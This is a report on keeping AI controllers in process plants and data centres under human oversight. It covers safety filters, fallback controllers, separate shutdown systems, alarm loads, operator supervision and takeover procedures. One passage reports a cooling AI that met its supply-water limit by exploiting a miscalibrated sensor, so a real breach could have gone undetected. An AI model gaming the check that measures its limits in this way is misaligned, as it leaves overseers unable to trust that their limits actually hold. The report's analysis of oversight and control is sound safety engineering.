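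Researchers are trying to shrink this reserve. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adapts the condition to random disturbances, and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines it with prediction intervals that adapt to the data. The drawback is that the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

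Sometimes the filter has no acceptable action to choose. When the feed jumped in the earlier example, the level climbed to the alarm because the outflow could rise only slowly. No filter could have prevented this, because the level would have passed its limit under every permitted action. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the main challenge is finding a barrier function whose limits the equipment can always hold, and applying the function is easier.

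For the vessel, engineers can get closer by borrowing the idea of a braking distance. The outflow may rise by 0.5 cubic metres an hour each minute. If the inflow exceeds it by *d* cubic metres an hour, the outflow needs *d*/30 hours to catch up, and the level meanwhile rises by *d*²/60 points. A better barrier function is therefore

*h* = 55 − level − *d*²/60

When the difference is 10, the last term reserves about 1.7 points, so the outflow must be rising at its full permitted rate by the time the level reaches 53.3 per cent. A difference of 30 needs 15 points, more than the AI's whole range. The engineers would then have to permit faster changes of flow, which disturb the column, or accept that the level will occasionally leave the range. Even the improved formula assumes that the feed does not rise again while the outflow catches up.

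### Tests of filters and constrained learning

Developers can also try to train the AI to respect the limits instead of adding a filter. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a score and learns to raise it, and developers can build the limits into this training. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that the standard ways of doing this mostly ensure that the limits hold on average, and only once training has finished. Process plants typically need them to hold at every step, including during training. For example, a vessel that spends nine hours at 45 per cent full and one hour overflowing at 100 per cent would still meet a limit of 55 per cent on average, because its average level is 50.5 per cent.

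A comparison from data centres suggests that filters work better than penalties. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first learned to imitate the existing control system and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. It broke temperature limits far less often than a system that was only penalised for breaking them, and it still saved a substantial amount of power.

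Developers can also give the AI fewer choices. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), an AI runs a simulated chemical process by adjusting its operating recipe, the set sequence of steps that makes a batch, instead of controlling the equipment freely. The researchers tested three versions from 50 starting conditions, counting violations and timing each batch. The version with the most expert knowledge in its scoring did best of the three, and all three avoided the instability of an AI that controlled the process directly. The benchmark, a predictive controller, still finished its batches fastest.

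Recent work on filters also relies on simple or simulated processes. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned filters on three standard problems, including a set of four connected water tanks. The tank tests covered only bringing the system to a steady state. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) puts a safety gate between AI agents and a simulated distillation process, and *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) combines a search for the safe boundary with cautious certification for continuous processes. Simulation is a sensible place to start because a bad filter could be dangerous on real equipment. But the people who write a simulation also decide how its sensors fail, so it is a weak test of the assumptions above.

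### Fallback and the Simplex architecture

If the AI stops responding or runs out of acceptable actions, a simpler controller has to take over. The Simplex architecture does this without requiring engineers to prove anything about the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified (here the AI), a trusted safety controller, a monitor that watches for imminent violations, and decision logic that selects which controller's output reaches the equipment. In an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the safety controller is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. In the vessel, it would be an ordinary level controller that opens the outlet when the level is high.

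The decision logic only has to check whether the safety controller could still keep the system within its limits after the AI's request is carried out, not whether the request is a good one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states in which it could do so "recoverable". With the braking distance above, and inflow exceeding outflow by 10, a level of 52 per cent is recoverable because it will peak at 53.7. A level of 54 per cent is still within the limits but is not recoverable, because it will peak at 55.7. Since the logic checks only at intervals, it has to switch at a slightly lower level, to allow for how much the level could rise between two checks.

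Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, which keeps each check fast. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the guarantee is only as accurate as that calculation. If the calculation is too cautious, the fallback will take over unnecessarily.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety controller and the decision logic must run correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash can stop both. A plant that runs the AI, the filter and the fallback on one computer may therefore have less protection than its diagrams show.

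### Requests from outside the plant

Some AI systems run in the cloud or on a company's office network, so the plant receives their requests as messages. The local controller should compare each request with its own list of limits, in case the message is corrupted or the AI's software has a bug. This second check won't catch a wrong limit that engineers copied into both the AI's list and the controller's. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the building's own control system could change an action before passing it to the equipment. Where that can happen, the AI needs a record of the action that was carried out, or it will learn to link results to actions that never took place.

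NAMUR, the process-industry association mentioned earlier, has a formal procedure for such requests, known as verification of request. Pakala and Diedrich (2025), in *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept*, explain that NAMUR's open architecture first gave outside software read-only access to plant data, and that the recommendation NE 178 adds a checked way to write. Their earlier paper, *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (2024), goes through the steps, using a published account of the draft:

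1. A server establishes who sent the request and whether that sender may make it.
2. It tests the request against rules that the plant's owner has written.
3. The system translates the request into specific changes to equipment. The sender can ask for less water in a tank without knowing which valve controls it.
4. The system checks that the plant is ready, for example that any staff who need to be present are there.
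5. It checks that each change is both necessary and possible. If one change in a group fails, it rejects the whole group.
6. It carries out the changes.

The system logs every request and reports back to the sender. This feedback reveals nothing about the plant's internal workings, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

Pakala and Diedrich tried the procedure on a model of a water tank. The outside software could send only two requests, to open or close the inlet valve, and the system would not close the valve if the water level was below the midpoint of its range. That rule uses the level at the time of the request, whereas a barrier condition uses the level that would result. NE 178 is good at blocking unauthorised or badly timed commands, but operators would still want a filter for authorised requests with bad consequences.

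### The separate safety layer

The safety instrumented system acts last, regardless of what the other layers have done. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these systems in the process industries. Its first edition, IEC (2003), requires the system to stay in the safe state until it is reset, unless the system's specification allows otherwise. The AI should not be able to issue that reset.

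The standard grades each safety function, such as "close the feed valve at 90 per cent", by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that act only when something has gone wrong, the levels are:

| SIL | Chance that the function fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
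| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Level 4 is rare, and the standard advises firms to redesign the process rather than depend on it.

Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Suppose each such failure would overfill the vessel, and the shutdown is a SIL 2 function that fails once in 200 attempts. The vessel then overflows about once in 2,300 years. If an unreliable AI drives the level to 90 per cent once a year, the vessel overflows about once in 200 years, because the AI triggers the shutdown more often, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. If the shutdown is needed more than once a year, the standard normally applies stricter criteria, meant for functions that work continuously.

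These calculations hold only if the control system and the shutdown fail independently. Suppose the company lets them share a level sensor, and the sensor sticks at 50 per cent once a century. The AI, the filter, the fallback and the shutdown then all receive a normal reading while the vessel fills. Unless an operator notices, this fault alone makes the vessel overflow once a century, however reliable the logic is. This is why the standard keeps the safety system separate. It allows a shared device like this only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable, and it requires firms to look for common causes of failure, such as dirt that plugs both a relief valve and a sensor. The two systems may exchange information as long as this does not compromise the safety system.

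Under IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), firms can count ordinary control as a layer of protection, but only for a risk reduction factor of less than 10 unless they build it to the standard. This second edition replaced the 2003 text and expanded the requirements on this point. A safety filter that runs in the distributed control system would presumably face the same limit, because its proof does not cover the computer or the sensor. ACHEMA expects functional safety to remain a separate layer even in an autonomous plant.

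### Google's data centres

Google's cooling system is the best-known example of an AI whose actions pass through several of these layers. The company began applying machine learning to its data centres in about 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version, which only made recommendations. One group of neural networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break the operating limits. In a live test, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 per cent.

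The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines was better. But they told the developers that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again.

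Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints.
2. Automatic transfer to a neutral state if the AI violates them.
3. A smooth transfer, so that the equipment does not suffer a sudden change.
4. Two checks of each action, first against limits that the operators gave the AI and then against the local system's own.
5. Constant communication between the AI in the cloud and the equipment.
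6. An estimate of uncertainty, which rules out actions in which the AI has low confidence.
7. Conventional rules as a backup whenever the AI is not in control.
8. A human override, which takes precedence over anything the AI does.

Much of this list covers what happens after the AI fails. It includes no separate layer like the vessel's shutdown, perhaps because an overheated server room mostly threatens equipment and service. Gamble and Gao also don't say how often the local check rejected an action or the backup took over, which would be the best evidence of how well the layers worked.

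Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, even though Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range. They credit the growing amount of training data. They may well be right, but the comparison is with the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of the gain.

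*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 2016 figure in 2018 because the work had not been peer-reviewed and others could not reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as reinforcement learning and will not until a primary source confirms that it was not simply predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, come close to confirming that the system used reinforcement learning, since they call their own method reinforcement learning and say its core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres.

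### Commercial buildings and later trials

Luo and colleagues' trials offer better evidence on savings. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Energy use was 9 per cent lower under the AI at the campus and 13 per cent lower at the other site. Trane's controller was a strong baseline because the team had tuned it beforehand.

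The savings grew during the trial, as they had at Google. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. For the growth at Google, Gamble and Gao mention only more data.

The AI kept within its observation limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The enforcement software worked as intended, but people had to keep correcting the limits it enforced. Facility managers had never had to write their limits down so precisely, and some combinations left the AI with no permitted action, so the rule-based controller took over again. That controller also sometimes did things that the AI's limits forbade, and the team relaxed those limits.

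The AI also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. The limit on the supply water was 45°F, measured by a master sensor, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher. The AI therefore set the chiller to 47°F, and the master sensor showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a discovery that saved energy, which is accurate if the master sensor was correct. If the master sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2°F too warm, and the error would have gone undetected because the limit was checked against that same sensor.

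Both trials were short, and the economics survey describes them as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) have since achieved savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre, with an AI that learned from existing records instead of experimenting on the equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing an AI's decisions on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the data centre, before they reach the real one. The twin adds another layer of prediction, and it will miss a drifting sensor or a worn valve unless someone keeps it up to date.

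## What supervisors can see and what they miss

The layers described above can keep an AI system inside its limits, but they do little about the mistakes it makes within them. If the vessel's AI passes every surge on to the column, or relies on a sensor that has begun to drift, no clamp or filter reacts, so the operator has to notice the problem.

### The monitoring loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves it alone. The effects show up in the next round of monitoring. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information never reaches the screen, because the operator overlooks it, or because the operator sees it and misjudges what it means.

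For the vessel, a useful screen would show something like this:

| What the operator must know | Example |
|---|---|
| State of the process | Level 52%; 60 m³/h flowing in and out |
| The AI's intended action | Lower the outflow to 56 m³/h and hold it there |
| Expected result and its uncertainty | Level 53.7% in half an hour, standard deviation 0.5 points |
| Distance from the limits | 1.3 points below the AI's limit by then, 16.3 below the alarm |

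An ordinary control screen shows the current readings. Unless it also shows the AI's planned action, an operator can't tell a deliberate rise in level from a fault. The forecast's uncertainty also matters, because the same predicted level can carry very different risks. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.5 points gives the level about a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding 55 per cent, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points raises that to about 1 in 5.

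According to Gaube and colleagues, a supervisor's easiest task is to take over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Finding errors in a system that appears to be working is harder. The hardest task is to step in only when the AI is wrong, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Some errors also develop too slowly for anyone on shift to notice. A model that gets slightly worse every week looks normal on any given night, so Gaube and colleagues want a separate group, such as the system's developers, to review its performance over longer periods.

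### How many alarms a person can handle

No operator can watch every reading, so plants rely on alarms. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* says that an alarm should indicate an abnormal condition that requires the operator to act. Each alarm takes time because the operator has to notice it, find the cause, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked. A stopped pump can be dealt with quickly, but a high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets takes longer because any combination of the six flows could be responsible. An operator may manage only a few alarms of this second kind in an hour.

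Hollifield, who sits on the committee for the alarm standard ISA-18.2, considers about 150 alarms a day per operator likely to be acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that three industry publications give the same maximum, 12 an hour. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, uses a definition in which the flood ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

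Average alarm rates can hide short floods of alarms. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, comfortably within the guideline, but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, 182 of the alarms in those two floods probably went unanswered.

Control rooms have often exceeded the alarm guidelines. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites two old studies. One found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes across 37 operator consoles in normal operation, and the other, from Britain, found five.

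On 20 September 2022, liquid naphtha overfilled a fuel gas drum at BP's Toledo refinery in Ohio. Two employees released it to the ground, the vapour caught fire, and two people died. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted 3,712 alarms at one operator position in the 12 hours up to the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6.10 p.m. An operator radioed the staff outside at 6.17, just after another alarm had signalled an even higher level. The position received 55 alarms in those few minutes. The screen showed the drum's alarm in the colour for high priority, but the CSB notes that alarm priorities can fail when an operator is overwhelmed.

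The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods to its ISA-18.2 standard, including their number, length and peak rate. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the society had agreed and given a timetable, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Unlike the Toledo operators, who had too much to respond to, an operator who supervises a reliable AI usually has too little. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is also a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hard ones, and the operator now gets less practice.

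Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Managers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

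Bainbridge points out that a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, and then asks a person to check that its decisions are correct. The operator cannot do this in real time, and can only judge whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and she was writing about computers that followed rules people had specified. When an AI has derived its strategy from operating data, the operator doesn't even have rules to check its decisions against.

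Good control can also hide a fault. Suppose the vessel's outlet valve slowly clogs. The AI opens it a little further each day, so the level on the operator's screen stays at 50 per cent. Once the valve is fully open, the AI can no longer compensate, and the level starts to rise. The valve's position would have revealed the problem weeks earlier, but an operator watching the level has no reason to check the valve.

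Operators need skill when they take over. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and takes over just when the process is behaving strangely. They also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which the next generation would not have.

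Researchers now have standard names for these problems. Situation awareness is knowing what the process is doing and where it is heading. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It includes failing to act on a visible problem because the machine has not flagged it, as when an operator sees the feed to the vessel climb and assumes the AI has allowed for it. Skill loss, or deskilling, is the decline in abilities that people no longer use.

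*The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits Bainbridge's paper and disputes the view that the operator is the weak part of the system. It argues that human variability is an asset and that few of the usual remedies would work without it.

### What experiments have found

Recent experiments test parts of this. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. Each participant faced two simpler faults in a tank, then a cooling failure that set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor within 18 minutes. One group had no special support, and each subsequent group had one more aid than the last.

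| Aid added | Effect in the simpler faults | Effect in the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Fewer alarms in the easiest fault, little else | Fewer failures |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response in the easiest fault | Little change |
| AI that spots the fault, warns of consequences and suggests steps | Faster reaction and recovery in both | No clear gain |

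The AI was most useful when the participants needed help least. In the flood, the only clear difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The older and duller remedy, sorting alarms by importance, reduced failures there, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3 times in 100. (With this many comparisons, a few such results will be flukes.)

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulation of the same process to compare two groups, 47 people in total, one with AI support and one without. The group with the AI reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but had lower situation awareness. The plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups. In their abstract, Abbas and colleagues nevertheless credit the system with increasing awareness.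 They probably base this on a correlation within the AI group, where people who followed the advice more closely, or found it easier to understand, had higher situation awareness, but this doesn't show that the advice increased it.

Eye tracking hinted at how awareness might fall. During the critical alarm, participants with the AI looked more at its suggestion than at the written procedure. This resembles automation bias, but the experiment treated the AI's advice as ideal, so following it was not a mistake. Both studies are limited as evidence about supervision because neither measured how often people notice that the AI itself is wrong. In both, the fault was in the plant and the AI was there to help.

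Research on older forms of automation comes closer to that question. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people did worse and were less aware of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They admit that few of the studies involved real operators in complex settings. Tao (2021) reports part of the same pattern for nuclear emergency procedures, where high automation gave good performance and lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness.

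Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found instead that licensed nuclear crews in a whole-plant simulator had better situation awareness as automation increased, and handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment never tested a failure of the automation, because the failure was a stuck valve and the automated procedure system kept working. They add that the awareness measure captured which readings the operators thought important rather than whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

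Jamieson and Skraaning used more realistic participants, which matters a lot because a licensed crew knows far more about its plant than a student does after a short briefing. But someone who supervises an AI has to catch the AI's failures as well as the plant's. The objection about the stuck valve seems decisive on that point, so the laboratory studies remain the better guide despite their less realistic participants.

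### Six alerts a day

Developers can give the operator a monitoring program that flags suspicious decisions. Suppose an AI makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The monitor flags 95 per cent of the wrong decisions, but it also flags 2 per cent of the sound ones. Over 1,000 days, the totals would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 274 | 14 | 288 |
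| Sound decisions | 5,754 | 281,958 | 287,712 |
| All decisions | 6,028 | 281,972 | 288,000 |

The operator gets about six alerts a day. One in 22 is real, or roughly one every four days. The monitor is fairly accurate, but sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, so even a low false-alert rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

An operator who works one of three daily shifts gets about two alerts a shift, or ten in a working week. The chance that all ten are false is 63 per cent. If it takes 15 minutes to check an alert, the control room spends five and a half hours checking for every real error it finds. An operator who dismisses every alert unread is right 95 per cent of the time. Even when an alert is real, dismissing it often has no visible consequence, because the error wastes only a little steam or a later layer contains it. Operators therefore usually see no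 harm in dismissing alerts until they dismiss one that matters.

Leaving alerts unchecked sharply reduces the monitor's value. If operators check every alert and always judge it correctly, 5 per cent of errors get through. If they check only half the alerts, chosen at random, more than 52 per cent get through.

As the AI improves, a smaller share of the alerts are real. If it errs only once in 10,000 decisions, the operator still gets almost six alerts a day, but only about one in 210 is real. If it errs once in 1,000, raising the monitor's sensitivity to 99 per cent hardly helps, because still only one alert in 21 would be real. Cutting false flags from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent helps far more, as about one alert in three would be real and there would be less than one a day. That may be worth some loss of sensitivity. If operators ignore more than about one in six of the original monitor's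 alerts, they will catch more errors with a monitor that flags only 80 per cent of them but rarely raises a false alert.

Standards that count alarms will not reveal this problem, because six alerts a day is far below the 150 that Hollifield considers acceptable. The calculation assumes that false alerts look just like real ones, but experienced operators can probably tell some of them apart. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a qualitative study of nuclear power plant operators, provides some support for the general worry. It reports that false alarms make critical alerts harder to recognise and add to anxiety, but it does not measure how fast people start to dismiss alerts.

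### Testing the remedies

Reducing the number of alarms is the remedy with the best practical record. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 badly configured alarms commonly produce 60 to 80 per cent of all alarm occurrences, many of them by switching on and off repeatedly. Engineers can find these by ranking alarms by frequency. They can then review every remaining alarm and delete those that require no action, which usually removes 50 to 75 per cent of the configured alarms. Hollifield worked for a company that sells such projects, but the student experiment also supports this remedy. Neither source guarantees that an operator would cope with twelve hours like those at Toledo.

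Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that show what the automation is doing, in three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. The displays helped when the automation worked on single components, such as controllers and interlocks, but not when it took over whole procedures. An AI agent that starts up a unit is closer to automating a whole procedure than an AI that adjusts one outlet valve, so companies should not assume that these displays will help people supervise agents. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that more transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but letting them choose how much to see brought no further gain.

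Showing how the process works may help as much as explaining the AI. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues report a marked advantage for "ecological" displays, which show the physical relationships that govern a process, in tests with licensed nuclear operators. The CSB similarly suggests that at Toledo, a display comparing the material entering and leaving each unit could have shown operators where the overflow was coming from. On the vessel, plotting the valve's position against the flow through it would reveal the clogged outlet.

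**Uncertainty displays.** Gaube and colleagues list valid confidence estimates among the cues that supervisors need, but the experiments above do not isolate their effect. Valid estimates are difficult to provide because an AI may report high confidence and still be wrong, as the neural networks in the cooling trials did. An operator who relies on such an estimate will then check less carefully in the cases that need checking.

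**Manual operation and simulator drills.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if management finds this laughable, giving them simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to concentrate on general problem-solving strategies. She did not test these measures, and the plant gives up some of the AI's savings whenever a person runs it. Still, the case for drills is strong. Toledo's operators often qualified on the crude oil unit with little or no experience of managing upsets, and the refinery had no simulator for its main tower.

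Adaptive automation, a related idea, shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that it improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. More limited research suggests that it also helps operators recognise automation failures and recover from them.

Bainbridge warned against making a system fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in a simulator avoids that problem, provided that operators know whether they are using the simulator or the real system.

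### False security

Green and Kak argued in 2021 that human supervision can create false security, because managers and regulators who are reassured by a person at the screen may accept a system they would otherwise have tested harder or refused. If that person cannot realistically catch the system's errors, supervision gives the plant someone to blame without making it safer. Gaube and colleagues favour human oversight but share part of this concern. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so, and they accept that in some settings oversight may be beyond human ability.

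This can happen without any AI, as it did at Toledo. The refinery's safeguards against an overfull drum included the high-level alarm and an operator's response to it, but that response depended on someone picking out one alarm among dozens. The CSB concluded that automatic safeguards could have removed the need to rely on people to drain the drum.

Defenders of supervision reply that poor design is at fault. Toledo's operators had an unfiltered alarm system, no overview of where material was flowing and no adequate guidance on when to shut the unit down. A company can fix all of that, and the experiments with alarm priorities and ecological displays suggest that people do better when it does. Gaube and colleagues take this view, and most of their framework lists things to get right, from the information on the screen to the authority and time to act on it.

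The reply is convincing for tasks that a person could do with better tools. It is weaker for Bainbridge's impossible task. The company gave the AI these 288 decisions a day because it makes them better than an operator would, and no display lets an operator verify them. The operator can still check results against limits and look for odd patterns, but the company should not describe this as checking the decisions.

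A company should measure how many AI errors its operators catch before it counts them as a safeguard. Trainers could plant 20 known errors in ordinary simulator shifts without telling the crews when. If the crews find 12, the company has grounds to expect them to catch about 60 per cent of such errors, regardless of the monitor's specification. The rate in real operation may be lower, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

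## How people take control back

An operator who spots an AI's mistake still has to correct it. The mildest way is to overrule one decision and leave the AI running, and the most drastic is to shut the plant down. The company has to decide beforehand who may use each kind of intervention, what the equipment does next and how the AI may resume. For the vessel described earlier, where an AI adjusts the outflow to keep the level between 45 and 55 per cent, the rules might look like this:

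| Intervention | Who may use it | What the equipment does next | How the AI resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one action | The operator | The valve keeps its current setting | It proposes again at its next decision |
| Change a goal or limit | The operator may tighten a limit; loosening one takes a process engineer and the site manager | The AI carries on under the new instruction | It never stopped, but a temporary change expires at the end of the shift |
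| Switch to fallback control | The operator, or software that detects a fault | A simple level controller moves the valve | The operator reconnects it after finding the cause and steadying the level |
| Take manual control | The operator | The valve stays put until the operator moves it | The operator hands over to the fallback first, and later to the AI |
| Emergency shutdown | Anyone who sees danger, or the safety instrumented system | The feed valve closes and the pumps stop | Staff reset the safety system, restart the plant and wait for steady running |

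### Overruling an AI that keeps running

Rejecting an action leaves the old setting in force, and that setting may be worse. If the feed has risen from 60 to 70 cubic metres an hour and the operator rejects the AI's request to raise the outflow, the level climbs by 10 points an hour. An operator who keeps rejecting the same request should probably change the AI's goal or take over the valve.

An action with several steps is harder to reject because the AI may be halfway through it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops an AI agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control. Either way, someone has to decide whether the agent should abort at once, finish the current step or undo what it has done. Undoing is not always possible. If the vessel's AI has sent liquid to a spare tank, closing the valves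 will not unmix it. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) proposes a program that returns the equipment to its last known safe state after a fault, then lets the operator repeat the step or switch to manual control. That suits a bolting robot, which can usually move back to an earlier position, but the vessel is harder to restore because liquid keeps flowing in.

Changing a goal takes more thought but may save the operator many rejections. Before an expected surge, for example, the operator could tell the AI to hold the level near 46 per cent. The trade magazine Drilling Contractor reports one speaker's view that staff on automated drilling projects are moving from making individual decisions to discussing whether the system should behave aggressively or conservatively.

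### Why stopping can be dangerous

If the operator disconnects the AI and nothing replaces it, the valve stays where it is while the feed keeps changing. Shutting off the feed protects the vessel, but it cuts off the supply to the column downstream and leaves the unit upstream with nowhere to send its liquid. Operators then have to restart everything, which is less familiar to them than steady running.

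Oil and gas drilling shows the danger more starkly. A rig pumps a heavy fluid, called mud, down the drill pipe, and the mud carries the cuttings back up through the gap between the pipe and the rock. The pressure in the well must stay above that of the fluids in the rock, or they will flow in. It must also stay below the pressure at which the rock fractures. Suppose those limits are 500 and 540 bar. The mud exerts 505 bar at rest, and pumping adds 20, so the well normally runs at a safe 525.

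If the pumps slow down too abruptly, the pressure may briefly dip to 495 bar, 10 bar below its resting value, and gas can enter the well. Mud also thickens into a gel when it stands still. If the driller (the operator who runs the rig's machinery) then restarts the pumps too fast, breaking the gel might add a spike of 20 bar to the normal 525, reaching the 545 bar at which the rock fractures. An abrupt stop or a hasty restart could therefore cause an accident in a well that had been safe.

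The figures are invented, but the mechanisms come from *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), a study from the Norwegian research institute NORCE. The software it describes continuously calculates how fast the pumps may speed up or slow down, and imposes a minimum wait when they restart after a pause. It also caps the flow, whether the request comes from the driller or the automated system. The limits still apply when a driller takes control back, which seems sensible because a person in a hurry can fracture a well as easily as an AI can.

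### Starting from the current valve position

When the fallback takes over the vessel, it needs to know where the AI left the valve. Suppose the fallback calculates the valve opening, in per cent, as

opening = *b* + 2 × (level − 50)

where *b* is a running correction that the controller adjusts slowly until the level settles at 50 per cent. The AI leaves the valve 62 per cent open with the level at 54. The fallback last ran a week ago, when *b* was 40, so its first command would be 40 + 8, or 48 per cent. The outflow would drop by 14 cubic metres an hour at a moment when the level is already high.

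To prevent this, the fallback should work backwards from the valve's real position. It sets *b* to 62 − 8, or 54, so that its first command is 62, and then adjusts from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Manual control needs it too, because the operator's screen should start from the valve's current opening rather than an old value someone typed in.

A smooth start preserves the AI's last mistake. If the AI has almost closed the outlet while the level is climbing, a fallback that starts from that position will open it too slowly. Near a dangerous limit, the fallback should move the valve at once, even though this jolts the column.

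### Controllability and the time condition

These interventions work only if people can observe the system and it responds to them. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), requires both for controllability. The system must show its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another external agent, so the vessel's fallback software would qualify.

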